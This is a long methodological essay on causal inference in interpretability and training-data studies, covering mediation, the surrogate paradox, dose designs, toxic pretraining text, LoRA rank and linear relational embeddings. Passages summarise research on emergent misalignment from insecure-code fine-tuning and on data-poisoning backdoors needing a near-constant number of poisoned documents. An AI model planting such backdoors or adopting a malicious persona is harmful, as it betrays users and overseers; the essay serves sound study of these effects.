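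Some interpretability researchers accept this limit. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) examines controlled edits to a model's weights and considers two possible mediators of the resulting errors, both involving how the model distributes its attention. Adding the mediators to a regression measures how much of the edit's effect they account for. Because neither mediator was randomised, the paper treats this as a descriptive check and does not use it to say what percentage of the effect the mediators cause.

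Epidemiologists often estimate an exposure's effect with and without adjustment for an intermediate variable, then credit the percentage difference to the intermediate. Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, showed that this percentage can mislead even with a randomised exposure and no confounding, if the exposure and the intermediate interact. With three yes-or-no variables, an individual might respond in any of 64 ways. Assuming that nothing ever has a preventive effect reduces these to 18, but the data still provide only eight proportions from which to work out how common each one is.

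A feature in a language model could interact with other things the model has learned. Suppose malicious answers require both a strong persona direction and some harmful know-how that training on bad advice stores elsewhere in the weights. Removing the direction from the model trained on bad advice eliminates the malice, so the feature seems to account for the whole effect. Adding the direction to a model that never saw bad advice produces no malice, so the feature seems to account for none of it. Both results are correct, but the two experiments measure different things, and no single number gives the share of the effect due to the feature.

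### The surrogate paradox

Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. This is one cause of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a marker (the surrogate) but worsens the outcome, as torcetrapib did. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named the paradox and showed that it can occur even when the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome.

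Suppose a developer fine-tunes three base models from different makers, each once without and once with a batch of manipulative messages that carry warning labels. Let D be 0 without the batch and 1 with it, F the strength of a feature for manipulation, and B the percentage of the model's answers that are manipulative.

| Base model | F without the batch | B without the batch | F with the batch | B with the batch |
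|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 12% | 2 | 11% |
| Second | 3 | 16% | 4 | 15% |
| Third | 5 | 20% | 6 | 19% |

The batch strengthens the feature by 1 in every model. Models with a stronger feature manipulate more, and across all six the correlation between F and B is 0.90. Yet the batch makes every model manipulate slightly less. One equation that fits is B = 10 + 2F − 3D. In this equation, the stronger feature adds two percentage points, and the warning labels subtract three by teaching the model to avoid such messages. A developer who looked only at the feature would discard the batch, and the models would manipulate slightly more without it.

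The same table would result if the feature had no effect. The three makes may differ in some third respect that affects both columns, while the batch directly lowers manipulation by one point. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the paradox requires at least one of three conditions: the treatment has an opposing direct effect on the outcome, as in the equation above; a confounder affects both the surrogate and the outcome, as in this alternative; or the treatment raises the surrogate in some individuals while the surrogate raises the outcome in others.

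*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a deadly case of the paradox. A drug was approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. A weaker direct effect can also make a surrogate useless. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that if a treatment's lethal side effects grow in proportion to its benefit through the surrogate, patients whose surrogate improves most may live no longer than the rest.

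*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions for ruling out the paradox in advance. Researchers can test these conditions because they involve only observed data. A dose-response study that measures the behaviour as well as the feature doesn't need them, because the sign of the total effect is already known. The paradox is a danger when the behaviour is too rare or too well hidden to measure and researchers have to rely on the feature to warn of it.

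### Experiments that set the mediator

The obvious remedy is to run two experiments, one that assigns the dose and measures the feature, and one that sets the feature and measures the behaviour. Many interpretability studies run the second. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026), for instance, first selects features that accompany successful reasoning and notes that this selection is only observational. It then activates or suppresses them and compares the results with those for random features. Its causal claims cover interventions within one fixed, trained model, so they concern b and not the route by which any training data affected behaviour.

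In the two-equation model, multiplying a from the first experiment by b from the second gives the indirect effect. Imai and colleagues warn that this "causal chain" approach fails when effects differ between individuals. Suppose that on half of the test questions the bad advice raises the feature by 3, and each unit of the feature lowers malice by 1. On the other half, it raises the feature by 1, and each unit raises malice by 2. The average effects are 2 and 0.5, so multiplying them gives an indirect effect of +1 point of malice. The true indirect effects are −3 and +2, which average −0.5. Researchers who study models can at least calculate the product separately for each question, which nobody can do for each patient in a trial.

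Imai and colleagues propose designs that vary the treatment and the mediator together. In the parallel design, researchers randomise only the treatment in one group, and both the treatment and the mediator in another. In both worlds, the first group gives the total effect of 8. In the second group, researchers set the feature to the same value in models trained at doses 0 and 4. The remaining difference in behaviour is the direct effect, which is 0 in the mediator world and 8 in the by-product world. Subtracting the direct effect from the total gives the indirect effect.

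The subtraction is valid only if dose and feature do not interact in any individual. Imai and colleagues doubt that this holds in one of their own examples, an experiment by Knoch and colleagues in which people accepted or rejected offers of money while magnetic pulses altered activity in part of the brain. The pulses made less difference with fair offers than with unfair ones. Even without the assumption, the parallel design narrows the range of possible effects. In the simulated immigration data, it put the indirect effect of the negative story between 0.09 and 0.69, a wide range that excludes zero. Among people who had not seen that story, the true indirect effect was close to zero, and the range was −0.36 to 0.36.

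The crossover design is meant to measure the missing quantity directly. Researchers observe each individual under one treatment and record the mediator, then apply the other treatment while holding the mediator at the recorded value. With people, the first round may influence the second. A researcher studying models can avoid this problem by training one copy at dose 0, recording its feature on each question, and imposing those values on another copy trained at dose 4. This gives B(4, F(0)) without assuming that dose and feature do not interact.

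Interpretability researchers already do something similar with prompts, called activation patching. In the version that *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes, they run a model on a clean prompt and store its activations, run it on a corrupted prompt, then repeat the corrupted run with one component's activation restored from the clean run. The indirect effect is the difference between the two corrupted runs. A dose-response study instead has to move activations from one trained model to another, which makes sense only if the same direction has the same meaning in both.

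All of these designs assume that a model behaves the same whether an experimenter sets its feature to 2 or the feature reaches 2 through training. Imai and colleagues call this assumption consistency, and they write that without it, an experiment that sets the mediator (here, the feature) provides no information about causal mechanisms. One of the weight edits in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* leaves the paper's summary measure of the weights unchanged by construction, but it can still damage the model's behaviour because it changes how the weights line up with the activations they receive. An intervention that sets a feature to the intended value can also disturb much else in the model.

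For mediators that are hard to set cleanly, Imai and colleagues suggest encouragement designs, in which researchers randomly nudge the mediator instead of fixing it. To study anxiety, they might ask some readers to write about a frightening memory. A gentle nudge is less likely to affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the mediator. But the design assumes that the nudge never lowers anyone's anxiety, and writing about fear calms some people down. The results also apply only to people who respond to the nudge. For a language model, the counterpart would be to steer with a small multiple of the direction, which keeps the activations close to those that occur naturally. An experimenter who moves the feature from 4 to 3.5 can estimate its effect over that half unit, but has to extrapolate to predict what would happen at 0.

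## More data or longer training: what the dose changes

An experimenter who increases the dose of one kind of training text must also either enlarge the training set or reduce the amount of other text. Either change might strengthen an internal feature even if the text under study has no effect.

### Three ways to raise a dose

Researchers measure training text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Training proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly in response to a batch of tokens. Let T be the number of tokens of the text under study, say toxic forum posts, C the number of tokens of all other text, and b the number of tokens in a batch. If the model reads everything once, then

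share = T / (C + T)

steps = (C + T) / b

Suppose a researcher has 20 billion tokens of clean text and trains on 2 million tokens per batch, so one pass through the clean text takes 10,000 steps. In an addition design, she keeps all the clean text and adds toxic text. For toxic text to make up a share s of the total, she must add sC/(1 − s) tokens, where C is the number of clean tokens. A 20 per cent share therefore requires 5 billion toxic tokens and lengthens training to 12,500 steps. In a replacement design, she keeps the total fixed and swaps 4 billion clean tokens for toxic ones. In a third design, she trains one model on a mixture that is 20 per cent toxic throughout and compares its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

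| Comparison | Toxic tokens | Clean tokens | Steps | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 to 5 billion | 20 billion | 10,000 to 12,500 | 0 to 20% |
| Replacement | 0 to 4 billion | 20 to 16 billion | 10,000 | 0 to 20% |
| Checkpoints of one run | 2 to 4 billion | 8 to 16 billion | 5,000 to 10,000 | 20% |

Comparing checkpoints takes the least compute but gives the weakest evidence. The number of toxic tokens the model has been trained on is proportional to the number of steps, so dose and training time are perfectly correlated and no regression can separate their effects. Any feature that develops during training will show a dose-response relationship with the toxic text, even one unrelated to toxicity, such as a feature for French.

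Checkpoints also differ in their learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment at each step. The rate usually rises briefly at the start of a run and then falls, so a model saved halfway misses the small, late adjustments that a finished model receives. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) avoided this problem in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* by training a separate model, with its own learning-rate schedule, for every point on their curves.

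Fine-tuning experiments often use replacement, which keeps the length of training constant. The hypothetical study of car advice does this, and so did Wang and colleagues when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of a fixed size.

### Eating more of one food

The choice between adding and replacing also arises in research on diets. Arnold, Berrie and colleagues (2020), in *A causal inference perspective on the analysis of compositional data*, distinguish two effects of dietary fat on body weight. The total effect is what happens if people eat more fat and otherwise eat as before, so that their calories go up. The relative effect is what happens if they eat more fat and correspondingly less protein and carbohydrate, so that their calories stay the same. They call the relative effect a joint effect because it combines eating more fat with eating less of the other two. When the total is fixed,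 as with the 24 hours in a day, researchers can estimate only the relative effect.

For training data, suppose that the strength of a feature is

F = F₀ + xT + yC

where x and y are the effects of a billion extra tokens of toxic and clean text. An addition design estimates x, and a replacement design estimates x − y. If both kinds of text strengthen the feature equally, addition will produce a clear upward curve and replacement a flat one. If clean text strengthens it more, the two curves will slope in opposite directions. Neither result is wrong, but a researcher who reports that "toxic data strengthens the feature" has to say which of the two she means. In a regression across models, *A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data* (2025) explains, an analyst who wants the effect of a swap must include the total if it varies and cannot include it if it is fixed.

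A relative effect also depends on what the new ingredient replaces. Tomova, Gilthorpe and Tennant (2022), in *Theory and performance of substitution models for estimating relative causal effects*, simulated diets and their effects on blood glucose. Eating 100 kilocalories of meat instead of fish raised simulated glucose by 0.16 mg/dL, but eating it instead of an average of all other foods lowered glucose by 0.78 mg/dL. They chose the effects for illustration, so these figures are not evidence about real diets. *Food Substitution Modeling Approaches* (2026) calls the first swap "specified" and the second "nonspecified".

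Two training experiments can use the same nominal dose of bad medical advice and produce different dose-response curves, because the advice replaces different data. Replacing good advice on the same questions removes exactly the examples that would have taught the model to answer well, while replacing a random slice of web text removes almost none of them.

Tomova and colleagues also warn against mixing units. If researchers measure foods in grams while holding total calories fixed, it is unclear what replaces what. Counting toxic posts while holding total tokens fixed creates a similar problem, since a forum post may be a few words long and a web page several thousand.

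### Toxic text in pretraining

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, used an addition design to ask whether developers should filter toxic text out of pretraining data. They suspected that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, and that this makes toxic behaviour harder to remove later.

Their argument begins with superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more features than dimensions gives them overlapping directions. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

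Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

where each v is a feature's direction, with length one. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as one of them. Steering along an entangled direction also moves other features.

In a toy experiment, very small networks were trained on sequences from three artificial sources, which together had 12 features to fit into four dimensions. The largest entanglement therefore cannot be below 0.43. One source supplied less data than the other two, with the shortfall varying across datasets, and ten networks were trained on each dataset. The features of the two well-supplied sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Those of the scarce source were more entangled, but they approached the same level as their data increased. Adding data from one source also enlarges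 the whole dataset and so lengthens training, but longer training should affect the other sources' features too, so it does not easily explain why the gap narrowed.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The training data consisted of a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, plus posts from the forum 4chan. They raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 and trained two models with different random seeds at each share. The total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with the most 4chan text trained for about 28 per cent longer than those with none. (The extra 5.6 billion tokens are 22 per cent of the larger total and 28 per cent of the clean text, so the top dose is not quite 25 per cent on either definition.)

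Li and colleagues kept the clean text constant so that nobody could attribute a harmful effect to a loss of clean data. That control makes sense for a harmful effect, but their main finding is a benefit, which could come from the extra training.

To look for the benefit, they first trained probes to distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones, one for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They compared models trained with no 4chan data and models trained with 25 per cent, the two ends of the range. Average accuracy was higher with 4chan, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points, and more heads reached a high accuracy. With only two doses, this comparison cannot show a graded response. The interval is also weaker evidence than its narrowness suggests if it treats heads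 as separate observations, because there were only two training runs at each share.

Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity becomes less entangled as toxic data increases, but they measured entanglement only in the toy networks. Higher probe accuracy shows that toxicity is easier to read from the activations, though its direction could still overlap with other features' directions.

Li and colleagues tested steering across the whole range of doses. They picked the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' activations away from toxicity while the model wrote. Without steering, the models' text became more toxic as the share of 4chan data rose from 0 to 20 per cent. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10 per cent and then rose, but stayed below that of the steered clean model. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts, and the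 loss, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |

Weak steering of the model with 4chan gave less toxic text than strong steering of the clean model and did much less damage to the model's predictions. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where medium steering of the model with 4chan and strong steering of the clean model gave similar toxicity (14.28 and 13.33) and similar loss (2.85 and 2.88). Fine-tuning the models to prefer less toxic answers also produced a dip. With direct preference optimisation, a common method, toxicity on the first set of prompts was 38.86 without 4chan, 26.88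 at 15 per cent and 29.34 at 20 per cent.

The toxic text or the longer training could have caused these differences. Li and colleagues report one comparison at equal training length, in an appendix. They took checkpoints at which the models had read the same number of tokens and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Accuracy rose from 31.2 per cent without 4chan to 32.8 per cent with a 20 per cent share of 4chan, then fell to 31.4 per cent. They report no equal-length comparison for the probes or for steering, although they could have run both on the same checkpoints.

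The missing control matters most for the probes, since 28 per cent more training could plausibly raise their accuracy by about one percentage point. Extra training explains the steering results less convincingly. At the 10 per cent share, the models had trained only about a tenth longer than the clean ones and predicted ordinary text slightly worse, yet steering left less than half as much toxicity on the first set of prompts. Extra training also doesn't explain why toxicity rose again at higher shares. Even if training lengths had matched exactly, though, toxicity might not be the cause, because 4chan posts are also shorter, more informal and more conversational than C4 text.

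### LoRA rank: equal steps, unequal training

Training can go further in some runs than in others with the same number of steps. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a dose-response pattern of this kind, where the dose is the rank of a LoRA addition rather than the amount of data. The rank is the width of the thin matrices that make up the addition, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

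They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on the insecure code of Betley and colleagues for 750 steps at each rank, then collected 800 answers to questions unrelated to code. As the rank rose from 1 to 8, 32 and 64, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4 per cent to 7.4, 5.1 and 1.3 per cent. The cosine between the model's average shift in activations and a persona direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, also fell, from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64. On a second, independent set of texts, the cosine was slightly negative at every rank and hardly changed between ranks 1 and 32.

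Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank addition has too little room for a specialised way of writing insecure code, so training strengthens an existing malicious persona instead. But the evidence for the trend is limited. They trained one model at each rank except rank 32, where they trained five with different seeds. Misalignment across those five ranged from 0.12 to 5.5 per cent, so some of the differences between the higher ranks may be due to chance. Versions of Qwen with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no trend, with misalignment at or below about 2 per cent at every rank.

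Rank also affects how closely a model fits its training data in 750 steps. To check this, Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank 1 and rank 64 runs at a lower and a higher learning rate. They had predicted that rank 1 would produce more misalignment at every learning rate. The table lists the six runs from the highest final training loss (the worst fit) to the lowest. The last column excludes code and incoherent answers.

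| Final loss | Rank | Learning rate | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.254 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.198 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 0.179 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 0.155 | 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 0.145 | 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.142 | 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The prediction held at the two higher learning rates and failed at the lowest, where the rank-1 model had learned so little that it wrote no code. In the last column, as the fit improves, misalignment rises to a single peak and then falls steadily. The extent of training therefore describes these six runs about as well as rank does. Perhaps misalignment appears while a model is learning the task and fades as it learns the task more exactly, whatever the rank. No rank-1 run reached as low a loss as any rank-64 run, so these results cannot separate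 the two explanations. Drake and Eberstadt therefore call the trend a dose effect rather than an effect of rank alone.

They have better evidence on the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. With the same training program, learning rate and number of steps, rank-32 LoRA produced 3.5 per cent misaligned answers and full fine-tuning 0.12 per cent. Full fine-tuning ended with a higher loss (0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.16 to 0.17), so it had not simply gone further in training. At a lower learning rate its loss matched LoRA's, but only 6 of 800 answers were misaligned. Most of the 800 were code, however, and among the 196 coherent prose answers the rate was about 3 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent in the rank-32 run of the original series.

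Runs matched on steps can still differ in how much the model has learned. Loss is a result of the training method, so matching on it resembles adjusting for a variable that the treatment has changed. Matching on loss may also require changing other settings, as it did here with the learning rate. If a difference appears in both comparisons, the extent of training is much less likely to explain it.

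### Count or percentage

Researchers can express a dose as a number of documents or as a percentage of the training set. The two usually rise together, so separating their effects requires holding one fixed while varying the amount of other text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and gave the larger ones more text, as developers normally do. The number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor hardly changed with model size. The largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same number of poisoned documents was less than a twentieth as large a share of their training data. Halving or doubling the clean text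 for the two smaller sizes also made little difference.

Souly and colleagues found that the curves of backdoor strength against the number of poisoned examples nearly coincide across model sizes. If they had plotted strength only against the percentage of poisoned data, each size would have had a different curve, and larger models would have looked far more sensitive. This suggests that a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples a model has seen rather than their share of the training data.

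For factual knowledge, a fact's share of the training data can matter more than the number of times the model sees it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies with web text and tested how many of the facts a model could recall. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the data, a model with 70 million weights recalled almost nothing, even after training long enough to see each biography about 3,000 times. Above a share of 30 per cent, recall improved after only a few hundred exposures. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a small model has limited capacity, and training favours whatever reduces the average loss most. When biographies are a small part of the data, they argue, using extra capacity to predict web text reduces the loss more than using it to memorise biographies. Using fewer biographies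 at the same share, so that each one appeared more often, helped the models to learn them.

The two results are compatible. A backdoor needs little capacity because it is a simple association, and clean text doesn't train the model to respond differently to the trigger because it doesn't contain the trigger. Hundreds of thousands of biographies have to compete with the rest of the training data for capacity. It is unclear whether toxicity or a malicious persona is more like the backdoor or the biographies. The experiment by Li and colleagues doesn't help to answer this, because the number of toxic tokens and their share of the data rose together. Whether dose is measured as a number or a share also affects how researchers should interpret word-frequency thresholds.

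### Controls of equal length

The simplest remedy for an addition design is one more run, of the same length as the longest, with other text in place of the toxic text. Suppose a researcher trained three models and obtained these hypothetical results:

| Run | Clean tokens | Toxic tokens | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and clean | 20 billion | 0 | 80.0% |
| Long and clean | 25 billion | 0 | 80.6% |
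| With toxic text | 20 billion | 5 billion | 80.9% |

Adding toxic text raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Adding the same amount of clean text raised it by 0.6 points, so only 0.3 points come from the text being toxic. Without the run with extra clean text, the researcher would have attributed all 0.9 points to toxicity.

When two training runs are the same length, the run with less 4chan data has other text in its place, and the choice of that filler determines what the comparison measures. More C4 would show the effect of 4chan relative to filtered web pages. Polite posts from another forum would come closer to isolating toxicity, because they share 4chan's informal style. Meaningless text might show the effect of extra training steps alone, but only if it is neutral, which Mohri and colleagues' experiments show needs checking.

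One experiment added junk to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge unfiltered archive of the web. One kind of junk was random strings of invented words. A model with 15 million weights predicted clean text less well after training on these strings, but larger models did almost as well as without them, and a small amount even helped slightly. The strings are therefore close to neutral filler, but only in a large enough model.

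The second kind of junk was additional web pages with the words in random order. These pages initially harmed models with 330 million weights. After about 11 billion tokens of training, with the same data repeated many times, models trained with shuffled pages had overtaken those trained without them, except at the highest dose. That dose was eight times the size of the original sample, and the model trained on it was still behind after 100 billion tokens. At the lower doses, whether shuffled text appeared to help or harm therefore depended on when training stopped.

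Mohri and colleagues could see this reversal because they used a crossed design, which combines different values of several factors instead of varying only one. They varied the amount of junk, the length of training and the size of the model. Souly and colleagues crossed three different counts of poisoned documents with eight combinations of model size and amount of clean text. They trained each version with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

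Comparing checkpoints can separate the effect of toxic tokens from that of training time if the runs have different shares of toxic data. Suppose one run's data is 10 per cent toxic and another's is 20 per cent, with batches of 2 million tokens. The first run reaches 2 billion toxic tokens after 10,000 steps, and the second after 5,000. If a feature has the same strength at both points, the count of toxic tokens explains it better than training time does. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with different shares of poisoned data and compared checkpoints in this way. The backdoor was about equally strong whenever the models had seen the same number of poisoned examples. Changes in the learning rate during a run can still complicate such comparisons.

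### Many experiments in one run

Crossed designs multiply the number of training runs, and pretraining runs are expensive. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments into a single run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens and modified 1.8 per cent of the data, mostly by replacing ordinary text with text for the experiments. A version trained on the unmodified data had the same random starting weights, the same batch order and the same final decline in the learning rate.

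In this design the experiments replaced other text, but so little of it that its absence should hardly matter. The two models performed almost identically on benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, with the modified model answering 55.15 per cent correctly and the other 55.51 per cent.

One run can also contain several doses. In one of the ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted test questions with their answers into the training data and repeated some more often than others. Four repetitions raised accuracy on the repeated questions by about 1 percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19. All the questions were used to train the same model, so training length was the same at every dose. However, this works only when each dose affects its own small set of items. It can't show how the amount of bad advice changes a model's general tendency to be malicious, because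 one model can't receive both a low dose and a high dose.

Running experiments together is valid only if they do not affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whether or not any of the others are present. To test this in advance, they take a partly trained model and continue training it for 100 steps, with about 1 per cent of the data coming from one experiment. They then measure the outcomes of all the experiments, go back to the original checkpoint and repeat with the next experiment's data. The results form a table with a row for each experiment's data and a column for each outcome. Large numbers on the diagonal mean that the experiments work, and large numbers elsewhere mean that they interfere. One further run contains the data from all the experiments.

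They checked that the method can detect interference by applying it to standard benchmarks, which contain similar questions. Training on the answers to one science exam, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on a harder one, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interference among their own experiments. They also varied the dose from 0.001 to 5 per cent of the data. The lowest dose generally had no measurable effect, while replacing 0.1 per cent of the data with mathematical problems raised accuracy on the easiest ones by 20 points. At 5 per cent, the model's predictions of ordinary text became slightly worse, which suggests that replacing this much data affects more than the target.

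The test runs for a hundred steps, so it may miss interactions that develop over a full pretraining run. It also looks mainly for effects of one experiment on another, not for effects that need three or more together. It could not cover an experiment on whether models reproduce texts they have never seen, because those texts must be kept out of the data from the beginning.

Bordt and Pawelczyk advise against combining experiments that change a large part of the data, which excludes doses like the 25 per cent 4chan data. They also advise against combining experiments that target similar behaviours, which is a problem for research on emergent misalignment. If insecure code and bad medical advice both strengthen the same persona direction, researchers cannot tell from a model trained on both how much each contributed.

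## Word frequency in pretraining text and linear representations

If a developer has published a model's pretraining text, researchers can count what is in it, though they can't assign doses once the model is trained. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the more often the pairs of names in a relation, such as France and Paris, appeared together in the text, the more likely the model was to represent that relation in a simple linear form.

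Merullo and colleagues write that they cannot draw causal conclusions from this pattern, because retraining models on altered text would cost too much. They also suggest that developers might improve models by adjusting the data to reach certain frequencies, which would work only if frequency is a cause.

### A relation as a linear map

A factual relation links a subject to an object. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the subject is Miles Davis and the object is the trumpet. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", its middle layers produce an activation vector s at the last token of the name. Its last layer produces a vector o at the end of the prompt, which determines the next word. The computation between the two is nonlinear, but Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations a single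 formula approximates it well for most subjects:

o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W, the vector b and the number β are the same for every subject and together form a linear relational embedding (LRE), which is a map from one set of activations to another rather than a single direction. Researchers calculate a Jacobian for each of eight example subjects. A Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of what is left of o after subtracting the Jacobian times s. The changes W predicts tend to be too small, and β corrects for this.

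Hernandez and colleagues score an LRE in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the formula and the full model give the same answer. The causality score comes from editing activations. To make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar, a researcher takes the vector o′ that the model produces for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and runs the formula backwards:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

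She then adds Δs to s while the model runs. In practice, she uses an approximate inverse that ignores W's weakest directions. The score is the share of these edits that change the answer as intended. Merullo and colleagues prefer this score to faithfulness, which can be high just because a model gives the same answer to almost every prompt, as early checkpoints often do.

The causality score comes from editing activations in a trained model, so a high score is evidence that the feature affects the behaviour, but not that frequent co-occurrence in the training data produced the feature.

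### Counting what the model had read

Merullo and colleagues studied 25 factual relations, covering 10,488 different subjects and objects, in three open models: OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J (6 billion weights). For the OLMo models, they reconstructed the training batches and counted every time a subject and its object appeared in the same sequence (the text a model processes at once). They could then calculate how many co-occurrences each model had been trained on by each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. For GPT-J, they had counts only for the whole dataset.

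A relation's causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times its subjects and objects co-occurred, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to show it. Any cut-off score would also produce some threshold.

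These figures describe relations rather than single facts. If one pair out of ten co-occurs 10,000 times and the others never do, the relation still averages 1,000. There are also only 25 relations, and measuring each at eight checkpoints does not yield 200 independent cases.

A model can answer factual questions correctly without representing the facts linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars when given a few examples, but the causality score for that relation was only 44 per cent. Each star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times on average in the whole dataset.

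Merullo and colleagues try to make up for the lack of a causal test by predicting frequencies from LREs, but even perfect predictions would not establish a cause. For relations the predictor had not seen, its estimate of how often an object appeared in the training text was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70 per cent of the time. Its estimates of co-occurrence were barely better than guessing the average.

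### What the checkpoints can rule out

Merullo and colleagues found that relations above the threshold had high causality scores at every stage of training. At 41 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the way through training, OLMo-7B already had good LREs for its most frequent relations, so a linear map can form without long training. Differences between relations at the same checkpoint cannot be explained by training length, because the model has had the same amount of training for all of them.

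Something else about the relations still could. Suppose that the pairs in a relation co-occur p times per billion tokens on average, and that the text is evenly mixed. After t billion tokens the count is N = pt, so

log N = log p + log t

The first term depends only on the relation and the second only on the checkpoint. A regression that adjusts for all fixed differences between relations and all differences between checkpoints therefore removes all variation in log N.

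The point in training at which a relation becomes linear can still help identify the cause. Suppose one relation's pairs co-occur 25 times per billion tokens and another's once. The first reaches 1,000 co-occurrences after 40 billion tokens and the second after 1 trillion. If each becomes linear at about that point, an explanation based on the second relation's difficulty has to account for why it takes almost exactly 25 times as many tokens. A similar match across many relations would be strong evidence that the count is the cause, for the same reason that Hill found it hard to imagine a confounder that rose in step with cigarette consumption.

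The published threshold is weaker evidence than this because it is an average over relations. An easy relation that passed 1,000 co-occurrences before the first checkpoint would score high at every stage, whether frequency or something else made it easy. The informative relations are those that cross the threshold during training. Merullo and colleagues also note that some linear maps form below the threshold, so frequent co-occurrence is not always necessary.

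### How relations differ

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, looked for other explanations of why LREs work better for some relations than others. They used a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, and 28 relations that partly overlap with the 25. Their frequency correlations differ from the earlier ones:

| What is counted | Merullo and colleagues, correlation with causality | Rohweder and colleagues, correlation with faithfulness |
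|---|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Subject | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Object | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because Rohweder and colleagues counted documents instead of training sequences, used rank correlations and scored faithfulness. Still, co-occurrence does not rank first in their results, so its lead in the earlier study may depend on the choice of relations and score.

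Relations differ in how many possible answers they have. When hundreds of athletes share a handful of sports, a linear map can succeed by choosing among a few options. Almost every company has a different chief executive, and Hernandez and colleagues found no linear method that matched GPT-J's answers for more than 6 per cent of companies, although the model named 69 of the executives correctly. They suggest that the set of names may be too large for a linear code at one layer. But companies and their executives may also appear together less often than countries and their capitals, so relations with many possible answers may also be the rarer ones.

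The names also differ in how ambiguous they are. Rohweder and colleagues found that the model associated the star "rho01 Cnc" with machining, because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. It also confused the actor Barry Sobel with a rabbi of the same surname. Star names are rare and often ambiguous, so the low score for constellations could be partly an effect of ambiguity, even though it looks like an effect of frequency.

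Some differences in LRE scores come from how they are measured. The scores usually consider only the first token of an answer, and OLMo 3 answered "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where they had studied. Two relations about years at first received perfect faithfulness scores because both the model and the formula predicted a blank space.

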